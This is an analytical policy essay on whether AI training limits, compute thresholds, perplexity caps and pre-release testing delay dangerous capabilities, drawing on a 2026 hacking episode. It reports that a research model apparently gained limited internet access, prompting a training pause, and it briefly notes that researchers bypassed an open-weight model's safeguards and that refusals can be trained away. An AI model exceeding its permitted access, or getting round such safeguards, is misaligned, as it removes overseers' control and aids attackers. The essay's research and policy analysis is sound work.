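No government has yet imposed a binding limit on training, so the closest evidence on what a few months' delay is worth comes from hacking in 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic describe as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level, so it gave the model only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing.

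The head start lasted about five months, until Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. On 17 September CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models.

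Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, but the same techniques failed against Claude. Anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away, so the exact percentage matters less.

The clearest demonstration is Epoch AI's Firefox experiment. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report that GLM-5.3 compromised every version released between 17 September and 26 October, each in less than two days. Each version cost about $1,000 to compromise, excluding preparation, which brought total spending on Firefox to more than $100,000. The team spent about the same amount on Chrome and failed, but they don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome would withstand a better set-up or a newer model.

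### What defenders did and what harm followed

During the five months, defenders in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. But that figure doesn't count completed repairs, and finding a flaw protects no one until the fix reaches the people who run the software.

A case from October shows how a repair can go wrong. Alpine Linux, a project that maintains an operating system, upgraded its copy of GitLab, a program that stores and tracks code. The upgrade left a flaw open in Ruby, the programming language GitLab uses. The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) reports that an attacker tried to use the flaw and that the project rebuilt the server.

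Firefox and Chrome now both issue updates every week. In the Firefox release of 27 October, Mozilla fixed an unpublished security hole that Ament and colleagues had reported to it.

The open-weight models also helped defenders after their release. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports Z.ai's claim that it used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. By the company's count, about 1,100 of the flaws were of medium or high severity, and some were around 40 years old. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used the earlier GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI.

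*Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026), a software developer's overview, lists eight serious problems that came to light within about a week in October. The best known was a pair of critical flaws in PHP, a language that many websites run on. *PHP2Shell* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that PHP's maintainers had to schedule emergency fixes after details leaked. GitLab disclosed a flaw that had been in its program since 2014 and received the highest possible severity score.

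Most of these events were disclosures, in which somebody found a flaw and reported it. A wave of disclosures may mean that defenders are clearing out old flaws faster, that attackers are close behind, or both. Some of the events were real attacks. Le Fil IA's *[AINews] Octobre noir* (2026), a machine-written French news summary and therefore a weak source, reports that the hosting company Zeabur was closing after intruders compromised 321,810 accounts. It also reports that Microsoft blamed a group aligned with China for a break-in at the software company ConnectWise. The group used an openly available tool for AI agents against more than 2,250 organisations, and sometimes gained privileged access in under three hours.

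It is unclear how much of this would have happened without GLM-5.3. An open-source attack tool can run on many models, and criminals were breaking into companies long before any model could help them.

### The April warnings and Lambert's reassessment

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, several people predicted what would happen if the wrong people got hold of such a model. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued in early October that those predictions had been wrong. By then GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month, with little visible effect. Lambert also wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos itself had leaked in April. He thought a leak would have led to more attacks, but by speeding up an existing trend.

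The October disclosures followed within weeks. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) compared the original warnings with what happened.

| Who, in April 2026 | Warning |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 7 April | Such capabilities would soon spread, and the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe" |
| The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, 9 April | Attackers would get unknown flaws in essentially all software, and "it would be chaos" |
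| The podcast host Rob Wiblin, 10 April | In the hands of criminals or hostile states, the model would be "an actual disaster" |

Lambert considers Mowshowitz's wording more reasonable than the other two, which he finds exaggerated. He largely stands by his October claim but says he is nervous about it. He expects an expensive change in how the whole industry maintains its software, and he no longer thinks "fine" is quite the right word for that. He argues that the disruption has so far been limited to companies that run large digital products and has not brought down public infrastructure. He also points out that an attack needs more than a flaw. To use the Firefox attack, for instance, a criminal would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

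His reading of September and October seems fair. His claim about April is much harder to support, because GLM-5.3 reached the public after defenders had spent five months looking for flaws with a comparable model. If that work made a difference, an open release in April would have had worse effects than the mild ones seen in September. If it made none, Lambert is right and the restriction achieved nothing. The published record doesn't show which is true, since nobody knows how many of the 10,000 flaws attackers would have found and used in the meantime.

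Barry's estimate leaves open whether GLM-5.3 fully matches Mythos Preview, so the April warnings may also have been about a somewhat stronger model than the one that later became public.

### Why the episode is not a test of training limits

Anthropic restricted access to a model it had already trained, but neither it nor anyone else restricted training. The episode therefore supports the first observation behind training limits, that the newest capability appears at the frontier and spreads some months later. It does not show what a limit would have done.

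A limit on training delays both a hacking threat and the best means of preparing for it, while withholding a finished model from everyone but defenders gives them a lead. Defenders found the flaws by running Mythos Preview on their own software. If a cap had prevented Anthropic from training it, attackers and defenders would both have spent the summer with weaker tools, and the flaws would have stayed in the software.

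Restricted access has that advantage only for capabilities that defenders need themselves. The advantage disappears for automated AI research, where the concern is the model's owner. It also depends on the owner's security, since one theft would have ended the head start.

We also can't tell from the episode whether stopping the American leaders would have slowed Z.ai. The company may have relied on American models' outputs, as the US government and Anthropic say other Chinese laboratories did, or it may have reached the same level alone. If it relied on those outputs, a limit on the leaders would have delayed GLM-5.3 as well. If it worked alone, Z.ai would have been the first to reach this level, and it would have published the weights after two weeks of safety work.

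### When extra months help

In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, called the interval between a capability's first appearance and its general availability an "adaptation buffer". She argues that governments can seldom stop a capability from spreading and should use the buffer to prepare for it. AISI likewise describes the lag of open systems behind closed ones in hacking as time to prepare, when defenders can use the best closed systems before others get similar ones without safeguards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to get the basics of security right and to use AI in their own defence.

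The value of a buffer depends on how quickly the protective work gets done. AISI's range of four to seven months covers 17 to 30 weekly browser updates, which is enough time to find a flaw, fix it and get the fix to nearly everyone. Hospitals and factories often run equipment that the manufacturer updates only once a year, and the chance of even one update arriving in that time is about even.

Extra time also helps more if the work done in it lasts. A repaired flaw stays repaired, so each month of work leaves attackers with less to find, at least in software that isn't changing quickly. But the period between publishing a repair and installing it is dangerous, because attackers can use the repair to locate the flaw. Arghire (2026) reports in *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* that attackers began using a critical GitLab flaw in September, one day after its disclosure.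 A project that finds thousands of flaws and publishes the repairs faster than users install them can leave those users worse off for a while.

For other capabilities, a delay of a few months achieves little. No software update can teach a grandparent to recognise a cloned voice, and voice cloning is already available. Making very capable AI systems safe requires research, and nobody knows how long it will take. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks getting the risk from such systems very low would take many years of slowdown. If the work takes five years, a three-month delay provides 5% of the time needed.

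Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more optimistic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued for slowing down so that work on risk prevention could keep up, and suggested that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities would greatly reduce the danger. The two disagree mainly about how close researchers are to a solution, and so about how long a delay would be worthwhile.

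One country acting alone can delay a capability for only so long. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If an American limit lasted longer than that without Chinese agreement, someone else would eventually reach the capability first. Lifland concludes that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

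### Overhang

A delay may cost something when it ends, because developers can then apply the whole overhang of unused methods and chips at once.

A simple model shows what that does to the timing. Suppose that a pause lasts d months and that a share s of normal progress continues in unused form, then takes effect on the day the pause ends. A capability that was x months away at the start arrives late by

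delay = d − x, if x is at most s × d
delay = (1 − s) × d, if x is larger

With a pause of 12 months and three quarters of progress continuing unused, nine months' worth of progress is waiting at the end:

| Months away without a pause | Month of arrival with the pause | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 9 months |
| 9 | 12 | 3 months |
| 18 | 21 | 3 months |

The year-long pause delays the nearest capability by nine months, which is a real gain, but it delays the most distant one by only three. It also makes the first two arrive on the same day instead of six months apart, so nobody can learn from the first before having to deal with the second.

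In this model, an overhang can cancel the delay from a training limit, but it can't make capability arrive earlier than it would have without the limit. Larsen and colleagues describe a possible worse outcome, in which unused methods leak or are stolen and speed up developers outside the agreement. A company that breaks the agreement could also return close to the original trend very quickly.

They nevertheless think critics give the objection too much weight. Almost every way of slowing AI down creates an overhang, including moving chips from research to other uses, since a company can move them back. An overhang makes a limit harmful overall only if the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time did good. The jump never comes if the limit lasts or if governments lift it in small steps. Restricting work on new training methods would shrink the overhang, and so would the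 cap itself if, as Gundlach and colleagues expect, it slows the discovery of new methods.

How far this reply succeeds depends on what defenders do during the pause. If they spend it repairing software, they will be better prepared for the jump than they would have been for gradual progress without a pause. If they only wait, the pause just makes the new capabilities arrive suddenly instead of gradually.

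### The pauses of 2026

Two leading companies slowed some of their own work in 2026, each for its own reasons. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported at the time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI also shelved the October release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after disappointing alignment tests, Reuters reported in September.

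As a precaution, Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted first to protect the weights better and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment.

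Lifland reports an AI Futures Project estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate comes from the group's model of how AI research might speed up as AI systems take over a growing share of it. This brings better AI systems sooner, and they take over more of the research in turn. The group runs the model many times with different assumptions, and the results vary widely around the median.

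The figure is small because the pause stops only one activity. Anthropic's researchers keep running experiments and improving their methods with the models they have, and the run that starts in January can use what they discover before then. This is the overhang on a small scale. In the formula above, losing two or three days out of 42 corresponds to about 94% of progress continuing during the pause.

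The same model gives larger effects for a measure aimed at the feedback loop itself. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on improving later models. Amodei has proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model separately to estimate how long such waits would delay superintelligence.

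| Measure | Milestone | Modelled delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pre-training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
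| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

A wait can delay a distant milestone by more than its own length because it applies again to every new model. Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is still modest because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly behind. All these figures assume more than Anthropic has promised. Lifland's figures apply the wait throughout the period of acceleration. For the longer wait, he assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which he considers generous.

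They also all come from one model, built by people who favour a much longer slowdown. But a model with a weaker feedback loop would probably not make the six-week delay look worthwhile, because the result mainly reflects that research continues during the delay. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) reaches a similar verdict on the 14-day wait without a simulation. He supposes that six more generations of Claude remain before AI reaches a critical level, so the waits would total 84 days.

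Amodei and Lifland can both be right about the six weeks, because Amodei means how much the delay hurts Anthropic in a close race, and Lifland means when dangerous capabilities arrive. Anthropic's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment before training began, so the delay will have served that purpose if the work is ready in January, even if dangerous capabilities arrive only a weekend later. The delay is far too short to gain the year or two that Amodei wrote about in September. Even the 60-day wait, at 126 days, would provide about a third of a year.

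## Writing a training rule that does not rest on computing power alone

A government may still want a training rule to delay AI capabilities or to get early warning of them. The rule's drafters have to decide what the compute threshold is for, what counts towards it, which companies the rule covers, and whether capping some other quantity would work better.

### The threshold as a first filter

The least restrictive design uses compute only to select models for testing. Heim and Koessler defend this kind of initial filter, and they also want it to make companies spend enough on understanding the risks. Measured capabilities would be a better guide than compute, but they can't be measured before a model is trained.

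A training rule can hardly avoid using some filter to choose which models to test. Hugging Face hosts more than 200,000 text-generation models, whereas Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 77 models will have been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026. Transformer's 2024 defence of compute thresholds, *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, argues that testing every new model would ruin many startups and mostly waste effort. It proposes setting the threshold just above existing models, testing every model that crosses it, and raising it if the tests find nothing dangerous.

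Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, argued against thresholds the same year in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. American law regulates banks differently according to the capital they hold, and banks still want to grow. But compute is a cost that AI developers already try to reduce, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. Ball also expects regulators to face a bad choice later. Raising the threshold to match the frontier would cover only the largest companies, which already test their models, while leaving it fixed would eventually cover much of the industry.

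Ball would still allow reporting requirements for the largest runs, so he is closer to Heim and Koessler than his title suggests. Neither side would use a FLOP figure to decide which safeguards a model needs. They differ over whether the law should require tests that the leading companies already run voluntarily. A legal duty matters most when a company in a close race is tempted to shorten those tests.

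Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) adds evidence that a model's size is a poor guide to its capability. Cohere, which develops language models itself, points out that Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperformed Falcon 180B, an older model with 22 times as many. A filter-then-test rule works for a case like Falcon, because a large model can be released from further duties if tests show it is harmless. The rule doesn't help with a dangerous model that the filter misses, because that model is never tested.

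A rule based only on computing power is likely to miss some capable models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024. It almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations to train, yet it beat many frontier models at programming and mathematics. One remedy is a clause that also covers any model as capable as those above the threshold. The European Commission's power to designate smaller models works this way, and so did some drafts of California's SB 1047. The drawback is that a developer can't tell before training whether such a clause will apply.

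### What to count towards the total

A threshold also needs a rule for which computation counts toward it, and the choice of rule can change a model's legal category. For example, a developer might use 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, 1.6 × 10^24 for reasoning training, and 10^24 to generate training data with a teacher model that took 10^26 FLOP to train.

| What the rule counts | Total (FLOP) | Result |
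|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 8 × 10^24 | Below every general threshold |
| All training by the same developer | 9.6 × 10^24 | Just below the European threshold |
| The same, plus generated data | 1.06 × 10^25 | Above the European threshold |
| The same, plus the teacher's training | 1.11 × 10^26 | Above the American thresholds too |

Heim and Koessler's case for counting only pre-training still holds in part. Later training is no longer a small addition. Ball and Ramakrishnan put it at 10% to 20% of the total by mid-2025, and for Cursor's Composer 2 it was far more. But remeasuring a model after every downstream fine-tune would still be impractical. A rule can account for both points by counting all of the original developer's training and ignoring other people's modifications below a set share, as the European Commission does.

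Ball and Ramakrishnan list further cases that a rule for counting compute has to decide. A run may crash and resume from an earlier saved copy, so the developer repeats some of the work. A new technique may use a lot of compute and achieve nothing. A future model might keep learning while customers use it, and counting all of its compute would then put almost every widely used model above the threshold. Each case has several defensible answers, and American states may choose different ones. Companies then have a reason to pick the interpretation that keeps them just below a threshold, which gives regulators a reason to audit them for it.

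The teacher's compute is the hardest item to handle. Leaving it out hides where a student's abilities came from, but including it would treat a student that cost little to train as a frontier model. *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025) discusses a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek trained on its own reasoning model's answers. It estimates that the final run probably cost under $1,000 and all the research behind it close to $1 billion. The first figure looks slightly low, since training on 4 billion tokens would cost about $3,000 at Z-Image's rental price, but the gap is still enormous. A student's developer also usually can't look up a closed teacher's compute, because the owner seldom publishes it.

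New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models when it was first passed, but amendments in March 2026 dropped that provision in favor of California's wording, according to Maldonado in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. A simpler option is to require developers to disclose which teacher model they used, without counting the teacher's compute toward the total. A regulator could then ask for tests when the teacher was among the strongest models available.

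### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan think these counting problems will get worse, and they propose regulating companies instead. The law would cover any developer whose yearly spending on AI research or on compute passes a set amount, regardless of the size of any one model. They expect this to cover five to ten American firms. American law has long regulated banks and insurers at the company level because their risky products change too quickly for product-by-product rules.

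A company-level law would cover OpenAI's small reasoning models because it would cover OpenAI itself. It would also cover work that involves no finished model, such as protecting secret training methods or guarding against insiders who sabotage safety systems. This makes it a better fit for automated AI research, where much of the danger arises inside the laboratory.

A spending test would miss a small firm that gets a dangerous capability cheaply. It would also cover companies that spend heavily on driverless cars unless the law defined which research counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan also leave specialised models aside, noting that identity fraud and distributing child abuse material are already illegal.

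California and New York apply their heavier duties only to developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. Revenue is easier to verify than research spending, but a laboratory can raise billions from investors and train a very large model before it sells anything.

| Case | Compute threshold alone | Compute and revenue | Research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small reasoning model from a leading company | Not covered | Not covered as a model | Covered |
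| 10^26 FLOP model from a rich laboratory with no sales | Covered | Lighter duties only | Covered |
| Image generator from a small firm | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Appenzeller and Perault want revenue to replace compute and training cost as the test for which companies a law covers. They write for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, so their employer would profit from the exemption they propose. They are right that a company with large sales can pay for lawyers and audits and that a startup often can't. But their examples of suitable thresholds include a Texas proposal set at $100 billion in revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic both earned far less than that in May 2025, when Appenzeller and Perault were writing, so a safety law with that threshold would have exempted both companies, which went on to build the strongest hacking models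 of early 2026.

Current federal policy also deals with companies, but through a voluntary accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that President Trump and six AI firms signed the accord, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, on 29 September 2026. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

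Lawfare reports that officials are considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, which the industry would run under a government agency's supervision. Its rules would be legally binding on all frontier developers, who could appeal to the agency and then to a federal court. Critics expect the companies either to capture the organisation or to be stifled by it. The outcome would depend largely on who sits on its board and how much power the agency keeps.

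### Capping perplexity

None of these designs limits how capable a model may become. For that purpose, OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested measuring how well a model predicts text instead of the compute used to train it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026) gives OpenAI's own figures and argues that laboratories should adopt perplexity, which measures this predictive skill, as a shared standard.

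Perplexity, which the Evo 2 team used to check what their model knew about viruses, works in the same way for text. A tester runs the model through text it has not seen and notes the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. Then

log-perplexity = average of −log p over all the tokens

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, so it is as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss. Lower values of both measures are better. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He proposes that developers agree not to cross a first limit until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's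 methods of reading a model's written reasoning.

A limit based on perplexity would have a clear advantage over a FLOP cap, because the regulator would not have to keep tightening it to offset progress in pre-training. When better methods or data let a developer pre-train an equally good model with a third of the compute, that model stays below a FLOP cap, but its perplexity is unchanged.

Perplexity's main drawback is that it measures only the first stage of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls perplexity an excellent research tool but objects that it misses much of what makes models capable. Kaplan's reply, published on 4 December, also includes Anthropic's figures and an offer to work on shared measures.

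Perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the published graph in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). A limit on perplexity set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released until late 2025, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. The graph may be somewhat misleading, because OpenAI had only a small amount of unseen text to test on. But *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that two models from the same period, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

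The best estimate of how much a perplexity cap would slow progress comes from open-weight models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the perplexity of the base models behind 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a line that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's general index from its release date and its base model's perplexity. At constant perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall. The first rate is 52% of the second, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If this ratio held under a cap, a year-long cap would still allow about six months of normal progress.

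That figure is probably optimistic for supporters of a limit, as Ivanov partly concedes. Laboratories that could no longer improve their base models would put more money and talent into later training. Kaplan expects a limit to push them towards more reinforcement learning, and Lorica adds that this kind of training has alignment problems of its own.

Log-perplexities are also hard to compare between companies, because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, and the values of −log p add up to 900 for each. If one model splits the passage into 1,300 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.69. If the other splits it into 1,700, its log-perplexity is 0.53, and it looks much closer to the limit. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit that ignored this difference would bind Anthropic first.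 OpenAI staff replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens solves the problem, and Ivanov's study made an adjustment of this kind.

Larsen and colleagues worry more about companies gaming the measure. In their deliberately silly example, a model that never uses the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it assigns zero probability to words that do occur, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would need to read the training code and data, and give the model some extra training that brings out hidden abilities. It may also be unclear what counts as gaming when a company has an honest reason to train for something other than predicting the next token.

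### Limiting the share of compute spent on research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a different limit, on the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. In the paper's example, a company without the limit spends 64% of its compute on capability research and another 2% on serving customers whose conversations it then trains on. With the limit, the total falls from 66% to 20%, and most of the freed chips serve customers.

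The company would log every job on its chips, recording who started it, which chips it used and for how long. People and AI systems would then sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, and the company would publish each group's share, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not classed as capability work. An outside auditor would check the figures. Dean and Larsen think that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if a company tried hard to cheat.

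A rule on capability research would cover work that a cap on training runs does not, including experiments with new algorithms and the use of existing models to do research. It would therefore leave fewer unused methods available when the limit ends. The hardest part is separating capability research from safety research, because a lot of safety research also makes models more capable. Dean and Larsen count such mixed work as capability research. They admit that they have no precise definition, and that executives might mislead the auditor or staff might mislead the executives.

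A limit on the share also weakens as a company buys chips. If one company's supply grew 4.1-fold a year, Kumar and Manning's rate for AI compute as a whole, 20% of it would equal the original 66% after

log(66 ÷ 20) ÷ log 4.1 ≈ 0.85 years

or about ten months. To hold research steady for longer, the permitted share would have to keep falling, or the rule would have to set an absolute amount. Like the perplexity limit, the scheme binds only companies that submit to it, and it has no effect on people who fine-tune a downloaded model.

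### How low a cap would have to go

A drafter who wants a training cap to reach small models could set it very low. The most developed proposal for doing this is a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI, which would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those from 10^22. The treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, and the ban is set low to leave a wide margin for better methods. But if the compute needed for a capability falls between threefold and tenfold a year, lowering a cap from 10^25 to 10^24 gains only one or two years.

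Applied to models whose training compute is known or can be estimated, the two lines would have these effects:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Under the draft treaty's lines |
|---|---|---|
| Asuka-FM (images) | 6.6 × 10^19 | Unaffected |
| Made-up speech example | 5.4 × 10^20 | Unaffected |
| Evo 1 (genomes) | 1.26 × 10^22 | Monitored |
| Stable Diffusion v1 (images) | 5.1 × 10^22 | Monitored |
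| Z-Image (images) | 3.4 × 10^23 | Monitored |
| Evo 2 (genomes) | 2.25 × 10^24 | Banned |
| DeepSeek-R1 (general) | 4 × 10^24 | Banned |

Even this cap would not prevent anyone from training a good image generator, and speech models trained with little computing power would go unmonitored. To monitor the speech model in the example, governments would have to lower the monitoring threshold almost twentyfold. Meanwhile, the ban would stop work on successors to scientific models such as Evo 2.

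Monitoring all training runs from 10^22 FLOP upward would also be intrusive. At 30% utilisation, a run of that size takes about 9,300 H100-hours and costs under $20,000 at Z-Image's rental price. One server with eight H100s could finish it in seven weeks. Companies and universities use servers of about that size to run models such as GLM-5.2, so inspectors would have to track many machines that mostly do no training. Splitting a run across several sites may weaken enforcement further.

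People who think superintelligence could be fatal may find those drawbacks worth accepting. The drawbacks are very hard to justify if the concern is fake pictures, and the treaty's ban would not withdraw any models already released.

### Testing before a developer publishes the weights

The last chance to keep a capability out of downloadable models comes just before release. A rule that applies then can be much narrower than a training cap, because the developer can still train the model, study it and sell access to it.

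Current law does this only in part. The EU's AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some paperwork, but not those that pose systemic risk, so developers of large open-weight models have to evaluate them and reduce the risks. California's SB 53 requires developers of models above its threshold to publish a report on each new model by the time they release it, and the largest companies have to include a summary of their risk assessments. SB 53 doesn't require a regulator's approval. The European Commission can restrict a dangerous model's access to the market, but if the model's weights are published, a restriction is useful only before the first downloads.

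Some developers test voluntarily, as Z.ai did in the two weeks before it published GLM-5.3's weights. Because users can remove a model's safeguards, it is most useful to test the versions that other people could make from it. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in 2025, it trained a copy to be as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking, then tested that copy. Testers should also allow many attempts at each task, since users will be able to try repeatedly.

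A release rule still needs a trigger, and compute is a poor one because distilled models can be small and strong. A regulator could require the full tests only when a model beats every downloadable model on a quick screening test for the relevant capability. A model no better than those already available adds little risk, so most developers would face only the screening test, and few models a year would need the full tests.

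The case for open release remains strong, and a rule that made it rare would do damage. Appenzeller and Perault stress that small companies can enter the market by building on models they could never afford to train. Open models also help researchers and defenders. Ivanov, for instance, could estimate the effect of a perplexity cap only because the base models were public. A test that delays publication by a few weeks does these users little harm, but they lose access to the model if it fails. The pass mark should therefore reflect how much a release would add to what attackers can already download, and how much defenders would lose without it.

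A government can enforce such a rule only against developers within its jurisdiction. The strongest open-weight models come from China, and no American or European law could have extended Z.ai's two-week wait.

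## Choosing rules for capabilities that a training limit cannot reach

Once anyone can download a model, or train one with too little compute for a threshold to cover it, a training limit no longer keeps its capability away from people who would misuse it. The law can then still punish the harmful act, ban tools made for it, close or clean up the sites that spread it, regulate the services that run models, control a physical step the offender must take, or make the target harder to harm. Most of the evidence on these measures comes from sexual deepfakes, because lawmakers have gone furthest there.

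### Punishing the act

The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish real or AI-forged intimate images of people online without their consent. It applies whatever model the offender used, so it also covers forgeries made with open-weight models or models that were cheap to train.

The first person convicted under the Take It Down Act, James Strahler of Ohio, harassed at least six women and sent AI-made sexual videos of one of them to her co-workers. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* reports that he had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone, so withdrawing any one of them would hardly have hindered him. 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that a court sentenced him to 15 years in September 2026.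 He had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child abuse, so his sentence is weak evidence of the penalty for the new offence alone.

Prosecutors may have less success against people who target one victim. Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) summarises a report by the news site Court Watch, which described three successful prosecutions by July, all of offenders who had targeted several women. Court Watch doubted that the Act would do much about former boyfriends, classmates or colleagues who make a few images.

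US rules on cloned voices in phone calls also regulate the act. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls, so callers need the recipient's consent. Weeks earlier, voters in New Hampshire had received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in a primary. The FCC fined the political consultant responsible $6 million for falsifying the caller ID, and a phone company that carried the calls paid $1 million. Both were in the United States and easy to identify. A fraudster abroad who is already stealing won't ask for consent to use a synthetic voice, so the phone companies are the more promising target.

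### Whether a new law deters people

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, looked for a deterrent effect in the spring of 2025. The House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April, and a week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down. The researchers followed three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025: the forum 4chan and two that they call A and B. For each one they estimated how much deepfake activity there would have been without these events, using other pornographic sections of the same site:

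effect in a week = actual posts − weighted average of posts in the comparison sections

They chose the weights so that the weighted average matched the deepfake section before 28 April. They then repeated the calculation for each comparison section, as if the events had affected that one, and ranked the sections by how sharply each departed from its estimate.

| Site and measure | Average weekly difference from the estimate | Rank |
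|---|---|---|
| 4chan, posts on a board for requests | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |
| A, posts in the deepfake section | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| A, newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| B, posts tagged as AI-generated | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| B, posts tagged as fakes | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| B, posts tagged as celebrities | −65 | 8th of 48 |

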